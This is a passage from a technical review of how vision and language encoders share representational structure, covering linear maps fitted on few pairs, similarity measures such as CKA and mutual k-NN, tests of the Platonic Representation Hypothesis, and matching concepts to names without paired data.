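Sun and colleagues tested the formula on chest CT scans and radiologists' reports, with d = 64. The strongest pair of directions had a correlation of 0.87, which gives r = 0.76 and a threshold of about 149 scan-report pairs. The second strongest had a correlation of 0.73 and a threshold of 184. A correlation of 0.3 would require about 775. The first few hundred scan-report pairs are therefore enough to detect the strongest common directions, but weaker ones require many more. The theory assumes idealized random vectors, but its predictions for the squared correlations in CT samples had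 a median error of 0.016.

They then fitted a ridge regression from the scans to the reports and used it to detect 18 medical findings. The score is the probability that a scan with the finding ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.687 with 50 pairs, 0.754 with 200 and 0.824 with 5,994. CT-CLIP, whose encoders were trained jointly on the scans and reports of about 20,000 patients, scored 0.733. Two hundred pairs work well here because the task requires only 18 yes-or-no answers about each scan, which takes much less detail than finding its exact report.

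SOTAlign did worse than ridge regression when Sun and colleagues fitted it on the same scans, scoring 0.644 against 0.727 at 100 pairs and 0.702 against 0.809 at 1,600. Unmatched examples therefore do not help with every kind of data. One possible reason is that the directions shared with the reports account for only 0.5 to 10.5 percent of the variance in the scan vectors, so matching by overall similarity depends mostly on differences that the reports do not mention.

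### Linear and nonlinear maps on the same pairs

If a nonlinear map did much better than a linear one on the same vectors and pairs, the encoders would share information that a linear map cannot reach. Choi and colleagues made an early comparison by training a small nonlinear network on top of both encoders. These are the P@10 scores from image to caption:

| Text encoder | Linear map | Nonlinear network |
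|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| RoBERTa | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| BERT, further trained on sentences | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa, further trained on sentences | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network scored higher than the linear map with BERT but lower with RoBERTa. Besides having a different architecture, it was trained with a contrastive loss instead of squared error and received a vector for each part of the image. Any of these differences could explain the gains with BERT. The 19-point drop with the improved RoBERTa probably reflects a training failure, since the linear map could extract the information from the same encoder.

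In *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You*, Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps and small nonlinear networks with the same loss on the same 80,000 COCO pairs, using a large ViT and RoBERTa. They also tested the effect of using the layers with the highest mutual k-NN instead of the last layers, and of adding a penalty called STRUCTURE, which discourages the map from changing each item's neighborhood.

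The penalty measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Each set is made by converting an item's similarities to all the other items into probabilities that sum to 1, first in the encoder's own space and then after mapping. A rotation leaves the similarities unchanged, so its penalty is zero, while a stretch that rearranges neighbors has a large penalty. The penalty therefore pushes an unconstrained linear map toward a rotation.

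| Procedure | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, nonlinear | Flickr30k P@1, linear | Flickr30k P@1, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 9.9% | 10.6% | 32.5% | 31.6% |
| Most similar layers | 10.5% | 11.4% | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Most similar layers and penalty | 24.7% | 25.1% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The Flickr30k scores are for finding an image's caption. Linear and nonlinear maps differ by at most about one point, while the penalty adds 14 points on ImageNet and 30 on Flickr30k, so keeping the encoders' own geometry mattered far more than using a nonlinear map. The size of the benefit depends on the setup. Roschmann and colleagues used 10,000 web pairs and stronger encoders, and found that the penalty added less than three points on ImageNet and almost nothing on Flickr30k. They also found linear layers more robust than nonlinear ones when pairs were scarce.

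In these comparisons, which use at most 80,000 pairs, a linear map does nearly as well as a small network when both are given one vector per picture and one per text. This supports the view that much of the shared structure is linear, but it does not rule out shared nonlinear structure, because a flexible network needs more data to learn a complicated relation.

Some of the missing information may also be lost before the map is fitted, when the vectors for all the words of a caption are combined into one. *ReLATE* (2026) describes each input by learned similarities computed from its whole sequence of vectors. In its experiments, replacing RoBERTa with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model not trained to produce sentence vectors, lowered the average retrieval score from 44.7 to 21.8 percent with STRUCTURE, but only from 59.3 to 53.2 percent with ReLATE. Qwen's vectors evidently contained much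 more information about the pictures than the STRUCTURE map could recover.

### Predicting which encoders will match

Several groups have checked whether the similarity of two encoders, measured before fitting a map between them, predicts how well the map will work. In *Harnessing Frozen Unimodal Encoders for Flexible Multimodal Alignment*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2025) measured similarity with CKA on COCO for various pairs of encoders, then trained a small network for each pair and tested retrieval on Flickr30k. The correlation between CKA and retrieval performance was 0.92. When they paired DINOv2 with 14 text encoders, retrieval performance had a correlation of 0.81 with CKA and 0.47 with the text encoders' average performance on language tasks.

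These networks are nonlinear, so the result does not directly concern linear maps. Maniparambil and colleagues did use a linear map in a simulation with 1,000 pairs of artificial spaces, generated from common hidden variables plus noise. The linear map fit better for pairs with higher CKA. CKA also tends to rise with the number of coordinates, so part of its success with real encoders may come from wider text encoders also being better.

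Mutual k-NN does not have that problem, and Roschmann and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.95 with retrieval performance after they fitted linear maps. Their encoders varied widely in quality and included weak ones such as ResNet-50 and BERT, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, the maps worked best where pictures and captions already had similar neighbors, as expected if the maps use structure the encoders already share instead of creating it.

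*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranked 36 pairs of encoders by their expected retrieval scores. In all eight evaluations, a version of CKA limited to the ten nearest neighbors ranked the pairs better than ordinary CKA, which compares the whole arrangement. The encoders' quality on their own tasks predicted which text encoder would work best with a given image encoder (average correlations of 0.84 to 0.93), but it was almost no help in choosing an image encoder for a given text encoder (correlations between −0.04 and 0.13).

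## Whether the match improves with model size, and how fine it is

Linear maps work best between encoders that place the same items near each other. If this agreement increases with model size, the maps should keep improving as models grow. Huh and colleagues claimed in 2024 that it does increase, and two groups tested the claim on newer language models in 2026, with partly conflicting results. Much of the conflict comes from the difference between coarse and fine agreement. Agreement is coarse if both encoders group dogs with dogs and cars with cars, and fine if they also place the same dogs closest together.

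### The claim of 2024

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted web text better also matched vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also tended to match more closely. The tests used 1,024 captioned pictures from WIT, a collection taken from Wikipedia, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The top score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference between the models.

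"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gave three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of these. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. The probability P(a, b) that events a and b occur close together is then the same whether one estimates it from pictures or from sentences. Huh and colleagues show that under certain conditions, contrastive training leads to an encoder f with

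⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where c is a constant. The image and text Gram matrices would then differ only by a constant added to every entry, and centering the vectors removes it. It follows that a rotation would map one space exactly onto the other.

Real captions are not one-to-one with pictures. Many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and, as Huh and colleagues discuss, a belief in free speech is hard to picture. They expected the information that pictures and captions share to limit the agreement between the models. In a small test on densely captioned photographs, longer captions did give higher agreement scores.

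### Larger galleries

Koepke and colleagues suspected that 1,024 items were too few to test fine agreement. They kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for their neighbors in much larger galleries, with up to one million pairs from WIT and 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images with accompanying text. The encoders were DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA with three billion parameters. Between the original gallery and the largest one, mutual k-NN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbors and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

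In a small gallery, the nearest item may have little to do with the query, because nothing closer is available. When the gallery grew from 1,024 items to a million, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 for OpenLLaMA. However, these closer neighbors differed between the two models. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbor in the vision model might be another car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car.

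Models can still agree when the gallery is large. With one neighbor (k = 1) and galleries of up to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. When Koepke and colleagues set k to one hundredth of the gallery size, the image-text score also held steady as the gallery grew.

The same pattern would appear if both encoders sorted items into the same 20 equal categories but arranged the members of each category in unrelated ways. In a gallery of 1,000 items, each category would have 50 members. An item's ten nearest neighbors in each space would then be a random ten of the other 49, so the expected overlap would be 10/49, or about 0.20.

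| Gallery size | Items per category | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1% of the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| 15,000,000 | 750,000 | 0.00001 | 0.20 |

The relation between the two spaces is the same in every row. The score with ten neighbors falls because the categories get larger, so ten items make up a smaller share of each.

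The real scores fell much less steeply than this. By the same reasoning, a score of 0.135 among 1,024 items corresponds to random arrangement within groups of about 75 items, or 7 percent of the gallery. A score of 0.008 among 15 million corresponds to groups of about 1,250, or less than 0.01 percent. Agreement therefore continues at finer levels of detail but becomes rarer. Some of the remaining agreement is an artifact, because in the examples Koepke and colleagues inspected, most matches in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

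A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues give about 800 times, which would fit a gallery of one million items. They argue that such multiples cannot establish convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

Whether agreement rose with language model quality also depended on k, the number of neighbors compared. In the gallery of one million, the trend disappeared with ten neighbors and returned with 10,000, which is 1 percent of the gallery. The original result used ten neighbors among 1,024 items, also about 1 percent, so it concerned coarse agreement. The same applies to the convergence on neighbors that Gröger and colleagues found with the same 1,024 pairs.

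Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the drop. It persisted when they reselected the best layers for each gallery size and when they used larger encoders or other model families. It also persisted when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions averaging 478 words, although these raised the scores.

### What the encoders share on ImageNet

To find out what the coarse agreement consists of, Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which has photographs from 1,000 classes. They had Gemini describe each photograph at several lengths, then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models that received the descriptions. They used the agreement between pairs of vision encoders as the same-modality ceiling.

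| Measure | Image-text agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each class | 77–85% |

CKA gives the most weight to directions along which the vectors vary most in both spaces. RSA weights every comparison between two distances equally, so minor directions can affect it by changing which of two nearly equal distances is larger. A high CKA and a lower RSA therefore suggest that the encoders match along the main directions and differ along the rest.

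The group tested this by keeping only the leading principal directions of each space. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all directions, while CKA fell by only 0.01. The three directions held 27 and 31 percent of the variance in the two spaces, but 80 percent of the weight in CKA. Adding the remaining directions lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision encoders and 0.003 between two language models, so those directions are not just noise.

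An example with invented vectors shows how this happens. The first coordinate separates dogs from cars in both spaces. The second encodes pose in the image space and breed in the text space.

| Item | Image vector | Text vector |
|---|---|---|
| terrier, sitting | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| terrier, running | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| poodle, sitting | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| poodle, running | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

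We can now add four cars whose first coordinate is −3, with the same four combinations of second coordinates, which here stand for the viewing angle and the type of car. If we use only the first coordinate, the two spaces are identical, so RSA and CKA are both 1. If we use both coordinates, RSA on straight-line distances falls to 0.76, but CKA falls only to 0.99. CKA falls less because the first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second, and CKA in effect squares that ratio.

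The mutual k-NN score depends on k, the number of neighbors compared. The sitting terrier's nearest neighbor is the sitting poodle in the image space and the running terrier in the text space, so the score is 0 with k = 1. With k = 3, the neighbors in both spaces are the other three dogs, so the score is 1.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Their within-class result complicates this conclusion, because RSA within classes came closer to its ceiling than RSA over all photographs. The two percentages are relative to different ceilings, so they are not directly comparable, but the models evidently share some of the arrangement within classes.

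Pairs from the same class also contribute little to the low RSA over all photographs, because with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, they make up fewer than one pair in a thousand. When the group replaced each class with its average vector, RSA rose to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision encoders. Averaging removes details such as pose and background, which also affect a photograph's distances to photographs in other classes. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to concern individual photographs, which helps explain why Li and colleagues' averaged concept vectors were comparatively easy to match.

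Longer descriptions raised RSA, but the gains leveled off at 100 to 250 words. Two language models given the same descriptions agreed closely at every length. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how the models organize information rather than from missing information. This is plausible but not conclusive, because both language models miss any visual details the description omits, so they could agree even if it leaves out information that DINOv2 uses.

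### Newer language models

To find out whether the trend of 2024 had continued, Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models, of which 19 came from the original study and 36 were newer. They returned to the original 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line that predicted a model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score, using only the 19 older models. They then tested the line on the newer ones with

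R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)².

Here aᵢ is a newer model's agreement score, âᵢ is the score the line predicts for that model, and ā is the average score of the newer models. A negative value means the line predicts the scores worse than their average does.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | R² on the older models | R² on the newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
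| HellaSwag | everyday inference | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The line partly carried over for the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in training, and failed for the other four. But when the group separately tested recent models with and without further training, such as instruction tuning, R² was negative for both kinds on all six benchmarks. It was also negative throughout when they measured agreement with RSA or CKA.

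Stronger models can still match vision encoders more closely even when R² is negative. Suppose the line predicts scores of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three models, and the real scores are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. The real scores rise linearly with the predictions, so their correlation is 1, yet R² is −54. The smoothed curves that Koepke and colleagues drew through all 55 models for RSA and CKA are more direct evidence of a plateau, because they flatten over the range of the newer models.

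Herbst and colleagues suspected the captions obscured the trend. They measured the correlation between language models' MMLU scores and their agreement with DINOv3 across 21 models, from BLOOMZ to recent Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models. They also used ten neighbors and 1,024 pairs, but drew the pairs from several collections.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
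| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| WIT, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M, short and written by a model | 0.26 | 0.25 |

ARC gave a correlation of 0.73 on DOCCI, while GSM8K gave no significant correlation. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC require factual knowledge, some of which also affects how pictures resemble one another, while arithmetic has little to do with what things look like. Correcting for chance and for the choice of layers left the DOCCI correlations for MMLU and ARC unchanged.

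Both groups find that agreement is unrelated to arithmetic performance in recent models, that better captions raise the scores, and that the scores are stable when k stays at about 1 percent of the gallery. They disagree about whether language models with more knowledge still match vision encoders better, partly because they asked different questions. Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer models fall on the earlier trend line, while Herbst and colleagues tested whether agreement rises across old and new models together. The correlation of 0.46 on WIT is compatible with newer models not fitting the line on the same captions. The weakest older models could also produce much of such a correlation even if agreement had stopped improving among the strongest recent ones.

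With only 21 models, these correlations are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and 0.03 to 0.74 for WIT. Both intervals assume independent models, but several of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length barely changed the correlation, so length cannot be the main reason DOCCI differs from WIT and CC3M. Herbst and colleagues point to how clean and informative the captions are, but the collections also contain different pictures. Running the same 21 models on the WIT pictures with newly written captions would show whether the captions or the pictures explain the difference.

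Their result concerns coarse agreement, since ten neighbors among 1,024 items are again about 1 percent, so it does not contradict the drop in larger galleries. Together, the two studies suggest that coarse agreement still grows with a language model's knowledge of the world, though more slowly than the line from 2024 predicted. Neither study gives evidence that fine agreement grows.

### Layers and dimensions

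Herbst and colleagues also found that, on WIT, the agreement appeared mainly in the later layers. For DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, it peaked between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. The final layers never gave the highest score and were sometimes far below it. A map fitted between final layers may therefore understate what two networks share, as Li and colleagues found with masked autoencoders.

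The group then used PCA to remove the directions with the least variance from each space before computing the neighbors. On WIT, keeping 40 percent of the variance preserved or slightly improved the agreement for most models. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120. On DOCCI, preserving the agreement required a larger share of the variance, but about 100 dimensions of the language space were still enough.

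A hundred dimensions is compatible with RSA peaking at three directions on ImageNet, because the two figures measure different things. RSA peaks when further directions start to add more disagreement than agreement to the overall ranking of distances. Later directions can still help both encoders find the same neighbors. The agreement collapsed when Herbst and colleagues kept very few dimensions, so the shared structure extends beyond the first few directions.

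A shared structure with few dimensions can still capture fine distinctions. For example, ten yes-or-no properties are enough to give each of 1,024 items a different description. The level of detail depends on what the shared dimensions represent and how closely the two encoders match along each one.

### Agreement on distances

A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so agreement on which items are neighbors does not guarantee that a rotation can match the two spaces. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement on neighbors from agreement on distances in 204 pairs of vision and language models, all tested on the same 1,024 image-text pairs from WIT. It used mutual k-NN and a second score, the share of links that the minimum spanning trees of the images and the texts have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links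 that connects all the items with the smallest total length.

Both scores rose with model size after correction for chance. You et al. take the tree as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods, but the tree is similar to a list of neighbors. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This helps explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

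They then required the distances to agree as well. After scaling the distances in each space, they gave every shared neighbor or link the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. The mutual k-NN score kept 86 percent of its original value at τ = 1, 39 percent at τ = 0.1 and 6 percent at τ = 0.01. The growth with model size also became weaker as τ fell.

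This shows that distances in larger models do not match those in vision encoders much more exactly, but it does not show that they differ greatly. At τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.39 corresponds to distances that differ by about 10 percent, and the strictest settings penalize differences of 1 percent or less. Retrieval can succeed despite small errors, but most distances in high-dimensional spaces are similar, so a 10 percent error can be large compared with the differences between competing words.

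### What a linear map can still carry

If the encoders shared only broad categories, a linear map could place a dog picture among the dog captions but could not pick out the caption for that picture. In the example with terriers and poodles, the text vectors contain the breed but the image vectors contain the pose instead, so no map, linear or nonlinear, could recover the breed from an image vector.

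However, the finer information can still be present when agreement between neighbors is low. Suppose we add a third image coordinate that is 0.2 for terriers and −0.2 for poodles, with the same split for the two types of car, and add a zero to each text vector. The sitting terrier's nearest neighbor is still the sitting poodle in the image space and the running terrier in the text space, so mutual k-NN with k = 1 is still 0. But the Procrustes fit now rotates the weak breed coordinate of the image space onto the strong one of the text space. The sitting terrier's image lands 1.28 from the terrier captions and 1.56 from the poodle captions, so the fit matches it with the right breed.

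The margin is small, and in real data other differences between the spaces could easily erase it. An unrestricted linear map could multiply the breed coordinate by five and drop the pose, which would make the match exact. Such a map can therefore amplify fine information in minor directions, which a rotation cannot do. This may be why Ruthardt and colleagues' linear projection could identify bird species that were not used to fit it, even though neighbor agreement on single pictures is low.

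A shared part of about 100 dimensions would also reduce the number of known pairs needed. By Sun and colleagues' formula, detecting a pair of directions with a correlation of 0.5 takes about 500 known pairs after reducing both spaces to 100 dimensions, and about 10,000 with 2,048 dimensions. However, the reduction keeps the directions with the most variance, so it could discard weak ones that hold details such as breed.

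Li and colleagues' retrieval scores rose steadily with model size, but they could have done so without any improvement in fine agreement. With ResNet152, P@100 rose from 47 percent for the smallest OPT model to 65 percent for the largest. If larger models only got better at placing names in the right group of 100 words, and the order within each group was random, P@10 would rise from 4.7 to 6.5 percent. The best pair's actual P@10 was much higher, but that does not show that fine agreement grew with model size. If it did, P@10 should rise proportionally faster than P@100.

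The experiments also covered different models. Li and colleagues tested language models from BERT to LLaMA-2, while Koepke and colleagues report a plateau among newer models, many of them stronger than Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The match could therefore improve across the older models and then level off among the newer ones.

Coarse agreement matters even more when no pairs are known, because an algorithm can use only the arrangement of points within each space.

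## Matching concepts to their names without any pairs

Most of the experiments so far used maps fitted on known pairs, even if only a few hundred. A stricter test uses no known pairs. A researcher has one image vector for each of N classes and one text vector for each of N names, and must match the names to the classes using only the distances within each space.

### Quadratic assignment

Let X(i, j) be the distance between the image vectors of classes i and j, and Y(k, l) the distance between the text vectors of names k and l. A matching π gives class i the name π(i). The best matching is the one that minimises

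Σ [X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j))]², summed over all pairs i < j.

This is a quadratic assignment problem. In the simpler linear assignment problem, such as assigning workers to jobs, each match has a fixed score, and fast algorithms find the set of matches with the best total. Here the score for naming one cluster of pictures "cat" depends on which cluster is named "dog". If Pᵢₖ is 1 when class i gets name k and 0 otherwise, every term of the sum contains a product of two such entries, which makes the problem quadratic. There are N! possible matchings for N classes, about 3.6 million for ten classes and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

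In this example with invented distances, picture clusters A, B, C and D show cats, dogs, horses and trucks.

| Clusters | Image distance | Word distance, correct names | Word distance, "cat" and "dog" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B and D | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| C and D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of squared differences | | 4 | 12 |

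The correct matching has the lowest total of all 24, although only two of the six distances agree exactly. The next lowest total is 12.

Now suppose A and B are both 3 from C and both 6 from D, with the other image distances unchanged. The correct matching and the one that swaps "cat" and "dog" then both score 10, and every other matching scores worse. Better text vectors could not break the tie, because exchanging A and B changes none of the image distances. A symmetry in either space therefore makes the answer ambiguous. Exact symmetries are unlikely in real vectors, but near-symmetries are almost as harmful, because a small disagreement between the encoders can make the wrong matching score better than the correct one.

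### Whether the correct matching stands out

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love asked whether the distances contain enough information to identify the correct matching. As psychologists, they wanted to know how children learn the names of hundreds of things with little explicit teaching. They scored each matching by its alignment correlation, which is RSA computed as if that matching were correct. For each possible number of correct matches, they sampled up to 10,000 matchings and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher.

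For text and image vectors, the rank correlation between a matching's accuracy and its score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. More concepts help because each one adds a distance to every other concept's profile, making the profiles easier to tell apart. With few concepts, many wrong matchings score higher than the correct one. Roads and Love call these misleading mappings, and measure how common they are on a scale from 0, when every wrong matching is misleading, to 1, when none is. With 10 concepts, the average was 0.50. Adding a third set of vectors, based on sound recordings, raised it to 0.61.

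Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by an average of 0.16 percent, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31 percent. A search guided by this score would therefore be more likely to confuse pears with apples than with violins.

Most of this evidence comes from image labels rather than an image encoder. Roads and Love built their main image vectors by counting which labels occurred together in about nine million photographs. The labels, which people and programs had attached, are already words. Roads and Love also report fairly high alignment with a network trained on unlabeled pictures, using one random picture per class. They did not offer a way to find the correct matching, and 300 concepts have about 10⁶¹⁴ possible matchings.

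### Starting from a partly correct answer

Li and colleagues tried three existing algorithms for aligning the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. All three produced degenerate solutions, meaning maps that did not match pictures with their names. Li and colleagues then took the map they had fitted on known pairs, added noise to it and used it as the starting point. From there, the algorithms could recover the correct map as long as the noise stayed below a certain level.

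The group suggest that enough random restarts might therefore succeed without pairs, but the number needed may be very large. A random rotation in 2,048 dimensions typically leaves a vector almost perpendicular to its correct direction, with a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so few random starts would be near the correct map.

Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, used known pairs to give the search a good start. They looked for the order of captions that maximises CKA with a set of pictures, which is also a quadratic assignment problem. Their main text encoder was All-Roberta-large-v1, which learned from pairs of sentences. With DINOv2 and 5,000 picture-caption pairs from COCO, CKA was 0.72 in the correct order and fell as they shuffled more of the captions:

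| Captions shuffled | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

CKA scores are roughly proportional to the square of the fraction of captions in place, because CKA compares relations between two items, and a relation stays correct only if both items are in place. When 80 percent of the captions are in place, about 0.8², or 64 percent, of the relations are intact, and 64 percent of 0.72 is 0.46. When only 10 percent are in place, 1 percent of the relations are intact, which adds less than 0.01 to CKA. A search that begins with a random order therefore has almost no signal to follow until it has found many correct matches.

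Known pairs, called seeds, remove much of this difficulty. The search can compare how similar an unmatched picture is to each seed picture with how similar a caption is to each seed caption, as ASIF does with its anchors. Maniparambil and colleagues used 320 seeds to match 500 new pictures with their 500 captions, so random guessing would get 0.2 percent right. They tested this on COCO and on NoCaps, which includes kinds of objects missing from COCO, and took the seeds from COCO both times.

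| Image encoder | Method | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | quadratic assignment | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| DINOv2 | similarities to seeds, as in ASIF | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| DINOv2 | least-squares map | 45.1% | 38.1% |
| ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet labels | quadratic assignment | 66.1% | 46.7% |
| CLIP | quadratic assignment | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| CLIP, with its own text encoder | cosine similarity | 97.1% | 99.5% |

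Quadratic assignment beat the least-squares map by about 20 points because it also used the relations among the 500 unmatched items. The comparison somewhat favors quadratic assignment, because Maniparambil and colleagues chose its seeds to cover the range of pictures but chose the least-squares map's seeds at random. For quadratic assignment, they grouped the pictures into 320 clusters and used the picture nearest each center as a seed. In a separate test on COCO, choosing seeds by cluster raised the accuracy of quadratic assignment from 57.3 to 65.5 percent. Accuracy also rose with more seeds and fell with more pictures to match.

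The 320 seeds are paired data, so the experiment does not show that the distances alone are enough to find the matches. The abstract describes the matching as "without any training", which is true of the encoders and the search.

### Ten classes and no seeds

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched concepts without any seed pairs. They tested concept vectors from 32 vision models and 27 language models, using several phrases containing each class name for the text vectors. Their first test used the ten classes shared by CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which includes pictures from ImageNet. With ten classes, a computer can check all 3.6 million possible matchings and be certain of finding the best one.

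They compared three ways to score a matching. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is the sum of squared differences between distances given above, except that it counts each pair twice. The other two were CKA and mutual k-NN. These are the average accuracies for DINOv2 with the text encoder all-mpnet-base-v2:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| CKA | 63.5% | 80.0% |
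| Gromov-Wasserstein | 69.5% | 79.0% |

Schnaus and colleagues chose Gromov-Wasserstein for the remaining experiments. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 points over 20 runs, each using a different random half of the pictures.

A random matching gets one class right on average, whatever the number of classes, so the chance level here is 10 percent. The largest models of three kinds reached these accuracies:

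| Image encoder | CIFAR-10, all-mpnet-base-v2 | CIFAR-10, All-Roberta-large-v1 | CINIC-10, all-mpnet-base-v2 | CINIC-10, All-Roberta-large-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 69.5% | 100% | 79.0% | 100% |
| DeiT, trained on ImageNet labels | 28.5% | 59.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 20.5% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

DINOv2 did best in every column, although it was trained only on images. Averaged over all the language models, the DINOv2 family led the next best kind of training by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on CINIC-10. Larger models did not clearly do better or have higher mutual k-NN scores within any family, so the kind of training mattered more than size, at least for these ten classes.

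With 32 × 27 = 864 combinations of models, some good scores could be luck. A random matching of ten classes gets at least five right about once in 270 tries, so about three of 864 independent random matchings would score 50 percent or more. Luck cannot explain getting all ten right in every run, since this happens only once in 3.6 million random matchings. However, the runs are not independent, because they share the same models and many of the same pictures.

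The table also includes failures that a better search would not fix. For DeiT with all-mpnet-base-v2 on CINIC-10, the matching with the lowest distortion was only 10 percent accurate. A cruder method based on local CKA reached a slightly higher distortion, 0.30 instead of 0.27, but matched 68 percent of the classes correctly. The lowest-distortion matching is a misleading mapping of the kind Roads and Love described, which is unsurprising with so few classes.

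In most other cases a thorough search was essential. For DINOv2 with All-Roberta-large-v1 on CIFAR-10, the best matching had a distortion of 0.32 and named every class correctly. An unseeded version of the algorithm that Maniparambil and colleagues used stopped at an average distortion of 0.55, with 38 percent of the classes correct. The algorithms that Li and colleagues tried could therefore have failed because their search was not thorough enough, rather than because of a lack of shared structure.

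These experiments use no image-text pairs to find the matching, but they use labels to sort the pictures into classes before averaging. Schnaus and colleagues also tried matching without labels. They grouped the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters with k-means, which uses only the image vectors, then matched the cluster centers to the ten names. With All-Roberta-large-v1 as the language encoder, 51.1 percent of the pictures got the right name using DINOv2 and 45.4 percent using DeiT. If every DeiT cluster had received its best name, 84.6 percent of the pictures would have been right, so most of the errors with DeiT came from the matching rather than the clusters.

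### Larger sets of classes

Checking every matching is impossible beyond a dozen or so classes. Schnaus and colleagues adapted a solver that Peter Hahn and Thomas Grant published in 1998, which computes a lower bound on the distortion of every possible matching. It works in repeated rounds:

1. Suppose that class i gets name j. Find the lowest cost that the other matches could add together with this one, which is a linear assignment problem. Do this for all N² combinations of i and j.
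2. Use those N² costs as the price list for one more linear assignment problem. Its solution gives a total that no complete matching can beat.
3. Spread the costs that this total leaves over back across the original terms, and repeat to raise the bound.

Each round solves N² + 1 linear assignment problems, each taking time proportional to N³, so the time per round grows as N⁵. Doubling the number of classes makes a round take 32 times as long. Schnaus and colleagues reduced the memory needed from N⁴ to N³ and tested the matchings produced along the way as candidate answers. When the best candidate reaches the lower bound, it must be optimal. In their comparison of solvers on CIFAR-100, this happened for problems of up to 40 classes.

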